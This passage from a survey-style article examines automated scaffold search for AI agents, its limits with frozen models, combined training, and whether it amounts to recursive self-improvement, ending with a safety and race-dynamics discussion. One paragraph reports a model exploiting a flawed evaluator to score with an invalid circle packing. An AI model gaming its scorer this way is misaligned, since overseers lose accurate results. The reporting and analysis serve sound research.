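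Most builders don't have 800 tasks, but they can also check the logs of the new model's runs with the seed for the failure each scaffold edit was meant to prevent. If the failure still occurs, the edit is worth keeping; otherwise, it may only be adding tokens to every task. Tools and facts about the environment are better candidates for reuse than reminders, extra checks and time limits, which are more likely to reflect how the old model behaved.

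If the old scaffold clearly scores better than the seed, reusing it is the sensible default. If the two score about the same, the seed is preferable because it is cheaper to run and easier to maintain.

Searching again makes most sense when the new model fails at basic steps, such as editing files or calling tools. Wang, Ge and colleagues continued the search for two rounds with each new model. With Qwen3-Coder, which struggled with the seed, seven of the ten scaffolds outscored the seed afterward. With DeepSeek V3.2, only two did, and both came from the same family of improvers. A short new search may not beat the seed, so the seed should stay in the comparison throughout.

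A new kind of task is a stronger reason to search again, since all ten bug-fixing scaffolds lost points on Terminal-Bench. After two more rounds, most had recovered only to about the seed's level, so a builder loses little by starting from the seed. The improver's instructions may also need to change, since the best guidance in VeRO depended on which agent was being improved.

In the remaining cases, cost can decide whether to repeat the search. A search as cheap as ELITE's can be rerun for every new model, but one as expensive as the Darwin Gödel Machine's is worth repeating only after the cheaper tests show that the old scaffold no longer helps and that code can fix the kinds of failures the new model has.

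## How far scaffold changes go when the model is fixed

Repeating a search for better scaffolding helps only while the model still makes mistakes that code can prevent. With frozen weights, such mistakes should eventually run out, because the same base model keeps doing the work and, in many systems, also writes the edits.

### Why gains should level off

Suppose an agent fails 80 of 100 tasks. In 35 of those failures, the model has the right idea but the scaffold causes an error, for example because the editor garbles a file or the program can't read the answer. In the other 45, the model misunderstands the problem whatever tools it has. Scaffold edits can then raise the score from 20% to at most 55%. Gains from each edit will usually shrink well before the score reaches that limit, since early edits tend to remove the most common faults.

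Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this into a short formula. If V₀ is the starting score, B is the highest score the agent can reach and ηₜ is the gain in round t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

In the example, B − V₀ is 35 points, so the agent can gain a full point per round for at most 35 rounds. If the rounds continue, the gains have to shrink toward zero.

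The formula holds for any score with a maximum, so a flattening curve doesn't show what B is or whether the model determines it. A scaffold can contain any program, and a program may do what the model can't do in its replies, like the one Gödel Agent wrote for the Game of 24. The 45 hard tasks that the example treats as out of reach may therefore be solvable. The limit depends on which programs the model can write and what information its tools can fetch, and could be far above the seed agent's score.

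### Different scaffolds, similar scores

Three agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved about half of their SWE-bench tasks, as we would expect if the model limited performance: the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week search (50.0%), the human-built OpenHands (51.0%) and Anthropic's simple scaffold (49%).

Switching the evolved scaffold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 9.5 points without further edits, as much as the last three self-edits had added with the older model.

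The agreement among the three scaffolds is weak evidence that they reached the limit of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do. Zhang and colleagues note that closed-source systems scored higher on SWE-bench and leave open whether a longer run would have caught up. Some of those systems may have used stronger models, so the gap doesn't show how much more Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done. People and language models may also have settled on the same familiar ideas and overlooked others.

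Scores from other self-editing systems have risen with newer models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. This is only rough evidence that the model matters more than the search, because the tasks and search method differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A newer model may also have seen more of the answers during training.

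Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues varied both the model and part of the scaffold. They gave mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small coding scaffold, four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet passed all the tests on 71% to 75% of the problems, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on 29% to 38%. Later rounds either started fresh, saw the previous code change, or saw both that change and which tests still failed, and the choice made no detectable difference. With 55 problems, though, the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

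In the most direct test of a minimal scaffold with strong models in 2026, Wang and colleagues found that evolving a scaffold with only a shell did not improve performance on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. They suspect that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

### What the edits repair

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) describe a self-improving system that can edit the scaffold and train the model. They observe that scaffold edits in earlier systems mostly change parsing, retries and dispatch (the code that routes the model's tool requests), and rarely add reasoning that the base model couldn't produce itself. This is their reading of the literature, not a count, but it fits the six edits behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

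Many of SIA's own edits were similar. When the task was to write a fast GPU kernel, the improver added a program that passed compiler errors back to the model in a readable form and another that measured the median running time.

On LawBench, where the agent has to name the criminal charge in a Chinese case description, the improver went further and rebuilt the agent around a conventional text classifier. The classifier learns from labelled examples, and the benchmark supplies 5,332 of them. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% as the classifier took over much of the work that the language model had been doing badly. On a task like this, scaffold edits can do more than tidy up the model's output.

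### Games where the scaffold still helps

Wang and colleagues got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, than on Terminal-Bench. They started from VISTA, a scaffold that other researchers had designed for these games, and switched off the part that updates its memory. They gave the agent 2,000 actions per game. In some runs the scaffold stayed fixed, and in others the agent could edit parts of it at any point during play.

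These are the average scores on the 25 public games:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own (Claude Code or Codex), fixed | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without memory updates, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, agent edits its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA, agent edits memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

With fixed scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better in VISTA than in plain Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Terra did far better in VISTA than in Codex. Letting the agent rewrite the whole scaffold improved both models' results by about 80% over the fixed version of VISTA.

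The improvement was spread across many games. Compared with fixed VISTA, full editing raised Claude's score on 19 games and lowered it on 4, and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's on 18 and lowered it on 6. In the game `tr87`, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The agents had written tools such as `frame_diff`, `link_states` and `route_markers`, which helped them explore and work out the rules.

Two features of the experiment limit what builders can learn from it. The agent edited the scaffold separately for each game and was scored on that same game, so the experiment didn't produce one scaffold that would help on new games. The budget also counts game actions, so an agent that pauses to write tools may use more computation per move than one that only plays.

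The gains were smaller on the five games in EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks. The games include the dungeon game NetHack and a theme-park simulator. The agents started from Claude Code or Codex and worked for 12 hours, with a chance to revise the scaffold after every three submissions or two hours. The average score over two runs rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on two of the games. Most of the edits were to the agent's memory. They helped it stop repeating itself and notice details it had overlooked, but sometimes kept it on one approach when it should have tried others.

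Scaffolds also matter to the strongest models. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. People wrote both harnesses, so the result isn't evidence for automatic search, but it shows that a frozen model can score 37 points lower under one reasonable scaffold than under another. Part of the difference may come from training, if OpenAI trained the model to use those features.

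### Headroom, unfamiliar tasks and detailed feedback

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why scaffold evolution worked on the games but not on Terminal-Bench. The first is that Terminal-Bench left less room for improvement. The models already passed about two-thirds of its tasks with only a shell, and many of the remaining failures may come from the models themselves.

The tasks also differ in how familiar they are to the model. Current models have probably had a lot of training on terminal work, so a reminder to save files early adds little. Nobody tells the agent the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, so a tool that records what each move did gives the model information it doesn't already have.

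The third difference is feedback. A game responds to every move and shows the agent how far it has got, so the agent can tell within a few steps whether its new tool works. A terminal task is usually graded once, as a pass or fail, at the end.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate any of the three conditions. The Terminal-Bench runs also used other models, a simpler starting scaffold and far fewer attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues chose models that could make progress without solving everything. That is a fair way to make differences visible, but it guarantees room for improvement.

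SIA's GPU kernel task suggests that scaffold edits may help little even when there is ample room for improvement and the feedback is precise. The best published kernel was about 12 times as fast as the starting one, and each attempt returned an exact running time, but scaffold edits alone made the kernel only 1.14 times as fast as it was at the start. The model seems to have lacked knowledge of how to program that chip, and running times don't provide that knowledge, whereas an agent in a game can learn the missing rules by playing.

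The room for scaffold gains also shrinks as models improve. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, so an evolved scaffold can't raise the score there. A builder can check for room to improve before running a search by reading 20 or 30 failed runs of the seed agent. A search could help if the model keeps losing track of facts it has already found, or repeats by hand something a script could do. If its attempts are well organized but wrong, a search probably won't help.

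### Can an agent widen its own reach?

An agent that writes tools and keeps them changes what it can do next, which complicates the argument for a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues focus on this in a September 2026 paper. They track the reachable set, meaning all the changes an agent can make to its work with its current scaffold. Gains must shrink while that set stays the same, and they can keep up their pace only if it keeps growing.

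One example is an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The script lets the agent check code changes it couldn't check before, so it can complete work it previously had to abandon, even though its weights haven't changed.

The argument rests on two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the reachable set while the weights W stay frozen.
- For those weights there is a highest quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

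If both hold, the agent eventually levels off at or below V*(W), but its progress until then needn't be smooth. Its score could stall at 50%, jump to 60% after it adds a useful new tool and stall again, so the first plateau may not be the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that AI companies' safety frameworks could miss a jump that comes from a rewritten scaffold, because they mostly schedule new tests around training.

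The algebra is short, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can't check whether the assumptions are true, and the second one is almost the same as the conclusion. On a benchmark that stops at 100%, some highest score must exist, but knowing this is little help in predicting how far the agent will get. For open-ended work without a maximum score, the second assumption may be false. A growing set of tools also doesn't guarantee steady gains, because each new tool may add less than the last.

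Their data fit the first half of the argument, that a fixed set leads to shrinking gains. In the mini-swe-agent experiment, Sonnet's average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 15.6 points in one round to 6.8 in the next and 2.9 in the one after. But the average would have fallen even without a ceiling, because the program stopped working on problems the agent had already solved, and these counted as zero gain in later rounds. The scaffold never changed during the runs, so the experiment couldn't test whether a changing one behaves differently.

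The researchers also looked at 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell from commit to commit. They found nearly the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. People also make their big changes first and polish later, so the decline doesn't necessarily come from a limit of the model.

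To settle the question, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and testing four scaffolds on the same tasks:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. The agent can run tests.
3. The agent can also search the code.
4. The agent can also write new tools during a run and keep them.

The experiment would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the argument is right, scores with each of the first three scaffolds should level off, at a higher level when a new tool makes new tasks solvable. The plateau should rise during a run only with the fourth scaffold. If the agent solves the same tasks with all four, the argument fails. Nobody has reported running this experiment.

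In the ARC-AGI-3 results, each of the two models scored higher when the agent could edit its memory, and higher again when it could also write tools. This supports the first assumption but isn't conclusive, because a low score in a single run doesn't prove that a game is out of reach. Claude scored 0.6 on `tr87` with fixed VISTA but 71.4 with plain Claude Code. The published scores also don't show whether the gains continued at the same rate or shrank within a run, so they don't settle the claim of continued widening.

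A stronger model may be better at extending its own capabilities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This process did better than ready-made optimization procedures when the model was strong, but worse when it was of medium strength.

Running more copies of an agent doesn't raise the performance ceiling, according to the same analysis. Picking the best of several answers can only match what the best single agent could reach, though it gets there sooner. A majority vote could do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. The researchers compared 30 agent runs from one model family. On 23 of the 55 problems, most runs failed, so a vote would have got 42% of the problems wrong, compared with an average of 36% for a single run. That difference is small enough to be chance.

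### Training the model along with the scaffold

If the model's weights limit how much scaffold changes can achieve, training the model should raise that limit. SIA tests this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs and decides whether to edit the scaffold or start a round of reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b. In the three published experiments, it edited the scaffold until progress stalled, then switched to training. Training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

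| Task | First scaffold | Best published result | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming criminal charges (LawBench) | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| GPU kernel (1,500 ÷ running time in microseconds) | 0.105 | 1.292 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training improved results on every task and produced nearly all of the gain on the GPU kernel. The LawBench figure of 70.1% needs the most caution because it isn't a held-out score. During training, the model earned its rewards by writing scripts that ran on the benchmark's test questions. Hebbar and colleagues have a separate set of 5,332 training cases, and basing the rewards on some of those would have kept the test questions out of training.

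They conclude that training gives the model knowledge that no scaffold edit can reach, but the gene-activity task is a poor example of this. The trained model's improvement came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell can't contain a fraction of a molecule. The scaffold search never proposed those lines, but it or a different improver could have.

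*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE; Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer a task directly or first rewrite parts of its own scaffold, such as its prompt or the code that retrieves examples. An edit at first affects only the attempt in which the model made it. The model earns a reward only for its final answer, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, updates the weights from those rewards. At the end of each phase, ordinary code tests the promising edits on validation tasks and makes the best one permanent.

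Luo and colleagues ran HASE on a geometry problem, once with the model's weights frozen and once with training. The goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The score stopped at 0.0219 with frozen weights and reached 0.0361 with training, about 65% higher. The published comparison seems to consist of one run of each.

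On a benchmark that asks for a diagnosis from a description of symptoms, HASE reached 87.0% with Qwen3-8B. The same model scored 59.4% when its prompt contained five examples. Meta-Harness had scored 86.8% with the much larger gpt-oss-120b and a separate coding agent to write the edits. Luo and colleagues don't report how much of HASE's 28-point gain over the five-example prompt came from the new scaffold and how much from training.

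HASE can also edit its own evaluator on some tasks, which most systems in this field forbid. In a circle-packing problem, the initial evaluator didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.5 with an invalid packing. A second evaluator, which the model couldn't edit, gave the same packing 0. Without this second evaluator, training would have taught the model to exploit the flaw. HASE rewards a change to its own evaluator only when it reduces a disagreement between the two. After two such repairs, the model reached a valid score of 2.636, matching AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs.

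In a third system, HarnessX, most of the gain came from the scaffold. According to TechTalks' *How self-improving harnesses are rewriting the agent engineering playbook* (2026), scaffold evolution alone gained 14.5% on average across ALFWorld, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, and training the model as well added another 4.7%. Together with SIA's results, this suggests that how much each method helps depends on what the model lacks. Scaffold edits help a lot on household tasks and web questions, where a model mostly needs tools and better procedures, while training matters more for specialised knowledge such as GPU programming.

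*Evo²* (2026) describes a way to train the model that proposes scaffold edits, based on how well its edits worked, while the model that performs the tasks stays frozen. Any gain then has to come from better scaffolds, so this design could show whether poor edits had been limiting the frozen agent.

Training needs an automatic scorer that can grade thousands of attempts. It also needs access to the weights, which rules it out for most commercial models. Hebbar and colleagues warn that when both change, the scaffold adapts to the current weights while the weights adapt to a scaffold that will soon change, and that both can learn to exploit the same scorer. It therefore makes sense to edit the scaffold first, as SIA does, and to train only when tools and instructions don't fix the remaining failures.

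It is still unclear whether combining scaffold edits with training beats training alone. A proper test would compare the starting agent, scaffold edits alone, training alone with the scaffold fixed, and both together, at the same cost. Neither SIA nor HASE includes training alone.

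## Is this recursive self-improvement?

Many papers on editing scaffolds, and on training models along with them, use the term "recursive self-improvement", but in different senses. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted these in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people apply the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into improving models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, or for improvement that runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition, which requires an AI system to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that AI hasn't reached that point yet.

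On the loosest definition, a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in that same agent is already taking part. For someone judging a claim about a scaffold, it is more useful to ask whether each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. That splits into five conditions:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The system edits itself | Find the program that writes the edits and see whether an edit can change it |
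| The edited system is a better editor | Give the old and new editors the same starting agent and budget, and compare the agents they produce |
| Gains build on one another | Repeat that comparison over several generations of editors |
| Gains do not die out | Compare successive gains on a measure that has no maximum |
| People do not supply the key steps | List who chose the tasks, diagnosed the failures and judged the results |

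### Editing itself, and editing better

Gödel Agent, Hyperagents and the Self-Taught Optimizer edit themselves, since their improvers can rewrite their own code. Meta Agent Search, AFlow and Meta-Harness don't, because a separate improver writes the changes and stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls in between, because its agents write their own edits but o1 chooses which edits to make. Zhang and colleagues define self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent changes its own components, which leaves out the system's archive of past agents and how it chooses which of them to modify.

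*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, with no stronger outside model, to attempt the tasks, read the records of its failures and edit its own instructions, skills and memory. The model keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without breaking tasks that passed before. It also writes down what it learned about making edits and reads those notes in later rounds, so in principle it can get better at editing too.

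On held-out questions from a legal benchmark, the share of answers that passed in full rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. These figures measure how well the system answers legal questions, and they could have risen even if the model never got better at editing. A direct test of its editing would give one copy of the model the accumulated notes on editing, give another copy none, and start both on a new field.

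Hyperagents provides the best evidence that the editor itself improved, because its evolved editor outperformed the original on a new kind of task when both started from the same agent. The Self-Taught Optimizer also provides some evidence, from five new problems.

### Gains that build on one another

Self-improvement compounds only if the first editor produces a better one, which then produces a third that the first could not have produced with the same budget. Comparing only the first and last editors can't show this, because a single repair could account for the whole difference, as it might for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

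Hyperagents compared only a starting improver with evolved ones. When it let a transferred system and a fresh one both keep running, the fresh one had almost caught up after 200 iterations. If the improvements compounded, the transferred system should have stayed ahead, although the difficulty of the grading task may have held both back.

*Harness^2* (2026) describes a system built to accumulate gains. The system works through a stream of tasks once, without access to the correct answers. The scaffold and experience from each task go into the improver's own scaffold, which then guides its work on the next task. A convincing test of such a system would be to save the improver after 10, 50 and 100 tasks and run all three copies on the same new tasks.

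### When gains fade

Suppose the first round of edits adds 10 points, and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total levels off near 20. For any r below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by (1 − r). With r = 1, every round adds 10 points, and with r above 1, each round adds more than the last.

| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
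|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | none |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart in a short search. In round five, the gain is 6.6 points with r = 0.9, 10 with r = 1 and 14.6 with r = 1.1. If each version attempts 200 tasks, the standard error of each gain can be as large as 5 points.

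The points in the table also can't be percentages of solved tasks. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even if the system keeps improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) avoids this by measuring the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. A fall from $8 to $4 counts as the same gain as a fall from $4 to $2, and no maximum score limits further gains.

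In the scaffold searches reported in enough detail to judge, gains shrink quickly. ELITE's first update, for example, supplied most of its gain. A frozen model probably limits how far scaffold changes can improve an agent. The shrinking gains are consistent with such a limit but don't prove it, because the runs were short and the scores were capped.

Burtsev also separates what determines r when AI systems help to build their successors. His reproduction number, named after the one for epidemics, is

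R = χ × a / σ

where a is how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives until the next system is ready, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose one unit of capability raises productivity by 20%, half of that survives, and the next step becomes 15% harder. Then R = 0.5 × 0.20 / 0.15 = 0.67, and the effect of any improvement weakens from one cycle to the next. If 90% survived, R would be 1.2 and improvements would amplify, with no change in the model's ability.

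In this model, more computers or researchers speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that a system amplifies its own gains, and a system that has just crossed R = 1 may look no different from one that hasn't. R can also fall back below 1 as the remaining research gets harder.

### What people still supply

In every scaffold search covered so far, people wrote the seed agent, chose the tasks and set the budget, and a company had already trained the base model. Recursa needs no expert to revise its notes, but people still provided the documents, the training tasks, the feedback and the harness, which stays fixed.

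It is an open question how much of the work people can do before a process no longer counts as recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead, and its members soon found they had to settle what the term meant. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points out that AI already speeds up some steps in building the next model while people do the rest. A process in which people only add hardware or approve proposals would be more autonomous, but they might approve changes they no longer understand because the AI tells them the changes are safe. On a smaller scale, a tired reviewer might approve an agent's edits to its own scaffold in the same way.

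The amount of human involvement matters a great deal for control, but it is a poor guide to whether gains will compound. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree, because a fully automated process can still fizzle out if new ideas become harder to find. Burtsev argues that a laboratory full of people can pass on most of each gain if they check and adopt AI-written work quickly, while an autonomous pipeline can lose most of it if its output keeps failing evaluation.

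### A step towards it, or an ordinary search?

Zhang and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards self-improving AI, in the tradition of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, but they don't claim that the self-improvement loop is complete. They argue that the agent rewrites its own code, that getting better at coding should make it better at this rewriting, and that its score kept rising after that of a version with a fixed improver had levelled off.

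A more modest reading is that these systems do ordinary program search. A model writes variants, a score ranks them, and the next round builds on the best ones. Hyunin Lee and colleagues at Sakana AI and UC Berkeley describe Meta-Harness, Meta Agent Search, AFlow, GEPA and AlphaEvolve as versions of one procedure that draws a limited set of candidates and ranks them. On this view, the Darwin Gödel Machine differs mainly in that the program it searches over is a coding agent.

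*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed, external test, while an open-ended one also changes the test or the mechanism by which it improves. The survey places nearly all the papers in the bounded group, though only one person checked the classification. *Co-Evolving Model Weights, Harness, and Task Solutions* makes a similar point about self-modifying coding agents, whose improvement is limited to what the surrounding evaluator can measure.

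If a system must be able to change its evaluator to count as recursively self-improving, a well-protected system could never qualify, because keeping the tests out of the agent's reach is the main defence against faked scores. A blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests making the tests harder over time while keeping them independent of the agent. For example, a coding agent that passes every test in a project might propose new ones, and a separate program or a person would decide which to adopt.

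The search reading is right about most of these systems, but it doesn't fully explain Hyperagents. A fixed test can still show that one editor is better than another, as the test in that experiment did. Wu and colleagues (2026) take roughly this position in their September survey, also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study has established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". They add that repeated optimisation is not enough by itself. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its conclusion fits the experiments.

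### Two loops, and how one could feed the other

Scaffold search and model development are both loops. A round of scaffold search can finish in hours and passes on code and text, with the same frozen model running every version. A round of model development passes on weights, training data and research methods. It takes far more time and computation, but the next round starts with a more capable model. Gains from scaffold search can fade while model development continues.

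*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), an essay by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, treats scaffolds as a route to self-improving systems. When she announced it, she wrote that harness engineering will probably move towards self-improvement and make automated research possible, which would in turn produce smarter models that need simpler harnesses. Many scaffold gains may end up inside the model, though someone will still have to specify the goals and the context. She also said it is hard to forecast how far recursive self-improvement will rely on harnesses. Early experiments with trained models and edited scaffolds are compatible with her view, but none has gone all the way from better harnesses through automated research to smarter models that need simpler harnesses.

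Execution traces offer a more direct connection. A good scaffold helps a model produce better work than it could alone, and a developer can train the next model on the records of that work. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, set out to improve the first half of this loop. (This is the Lee of the search comparison above, not of Meta-Harness.) Their scaffold is a written plan in the agent's prompt. It lists the roles of several agents, their instructions, what each must report to the others and the order of the steps. Each round then works as follows:

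1. The agent carries out the task with the current plan.
2. A second model compares the result with the one from the previous plan and picks the better.
3. A third model reads the plan and the history of these verdicts, and rewrites the plan. It never sees the judging criteria.

This takes one agent run and one comparison per round, far less than scoring a whole population of candidates.

A model created the 30 test tasks by turning job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmacy into small machine-learning projects. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum setting. With Opus 4.8, the final plan also beat a setting that can start several sub-agents, and a run cost 60% less.

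That saving seems to exclude the cost of the search. An agent at the second revision has already done the task twice. If all three runs cost about the same, together they would cost 5.1 times as much as the basic agent, compared with 4.15 times for the setting with sub-agents. The plan reduces the total cost only if the user does similar work again. The judges were also language models. Each plan was tested on the task it had been written for, so the wins don't show that a plan would help on another task.

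Despite its name, the method only partly fits the conditions. The base model, the rewriting model's prompt and the judge stay fixed, so the agent gets better plans but the rewriting model doesn't improve. The gains levelled off after two to four rounds. Each rewrite also changed the text of the plans less, with a similarity between successive versions of 0.82 after the first rewrite, then 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Sonnet with an evolved plan still didn't consistently match the newer Opus 4.7.

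Lee, Xu and colleagues didn't train a model on the traces, so the second half of their loop remains untested. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a system that does something close to it. When a model fails under its normal scaffold, the system tries the same task under sibling scaffolds and trains the model on the behaviour that succeeded. For example, a model that passes only when its scaffold forces it to run the tests might learn to run them without being told. The trained model then fails on different tasks, and those failures guide the next round. But the training method, the verifier and the sibling scaffolds stay fixed, so nothing in the loop makes it better at finding improvements.

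An agent can also contribute by changing how the next model learns. *NeoHorse-1* cites AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can modify training algorithms so that later runs inherit the improvement.

### Is the larger loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimated how strongly AI progress now feeds itself. They work with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their baseline model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

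x + y × z > 1

Here z is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and y is the effect of capability on how fast researchers find further algorithmic improvements. x is the direct effect of past progress on that rate, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder.

Suppose x = 0.2, y = 0.8 and z = 0.7. The total is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.76, so with a constant number of researchers and computers, progress would continue but its percentage growth rate would fall. A weak link in the chain reduces the whole product, so if better scaffolds improved the training data but the data hardly improved the next model, that loop would add little.

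For the actual estimate, they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the current gain is about 9%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger.

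The estimate depends on engineers' own reports and a simplified model, and Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note. They also say that nobody can rule out a substantial acceleration. An acceleration could be temporary if AI speeds up only part of the work. If training a model involves two steps that cost $10 million each, and AI keeps halving the cost of one of them, the total falls from $20 million to $15 million and then $12.5 million, but stays above $10 million. Automatic scaffold search could cause a temporary acceleration of this kind, since it speeds up work that a computer can check quickly.

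Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computers to a problem brings more loss and repetition. In the r table, this is roughly r = 1, where gains continue but don't speed up.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with stronger feedback, where software research is fully automated along with 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. This doesn't contradict the 9% estimate, because the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which nobody has reached.

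### The argument about safety

Conitzer's November 2026 argument concerns AI systems that build their successors, so it applies to a scaffold search only if that search contributes to building them. He accepts that the process may fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI. If it takes off, he sees three possible outcomes. The resulting AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still working mainly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories, but reason in ways people can follow. Or it might understand the world in terms people can't grasp, and then they couldn't judge its decisions or give useful feedback.

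These outcomes call for different preparations. Better cybersecurity would help with the first but do little about the third. Conitzer argues that nobody can assert that the process is safe, since researchers have no clear framework for predicting which outcome to expect.

One common answer is to have AI systems research how to keep later systems aligned with human interests. Conitzer would welcome the help, but he objects that building a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right without understanding what comes next. He also notes that Anthropic expects ordinary bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to learn a drug's long-term effects, to limit how fast daily life changes. If so, sudden upheaval is less likely, but an AI could still act against people's wishes.

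He then asks why two companies or countries might start anyway. Each gains 1 from starting, and each process is expected to cost both sides d in damage. These are the payoffs for one side:

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this side starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4, damage adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| d = 3/4, damage adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
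| d = 3/2, damage adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| d = 3/2, damage happens only once | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

With d = 1/4, both sides do better by starting. With d = 3/4, each side gains by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that people often use to describe the race. With d = 3/2 and damage that adds up, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish side.

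In the last row, the catastrophe can happen only once, so a second process adds no further risk. If the other side has started, joining in improves the payoff from −3/2 to −1/2. If it hasn't, holding back is better. Both sides could therefore start because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did. An agreement that both sides trusted would remove the reason to start.

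The game leaves out differences between the players and treats starting as a single decision, which Conitzer acknowledges is a simplification. The main disagreement is over d. People who expect the gains to fade will put it near zero and see little reason to coordinate, while those who think the gains could compound have a reason to want the agreement before anyone has measured r.
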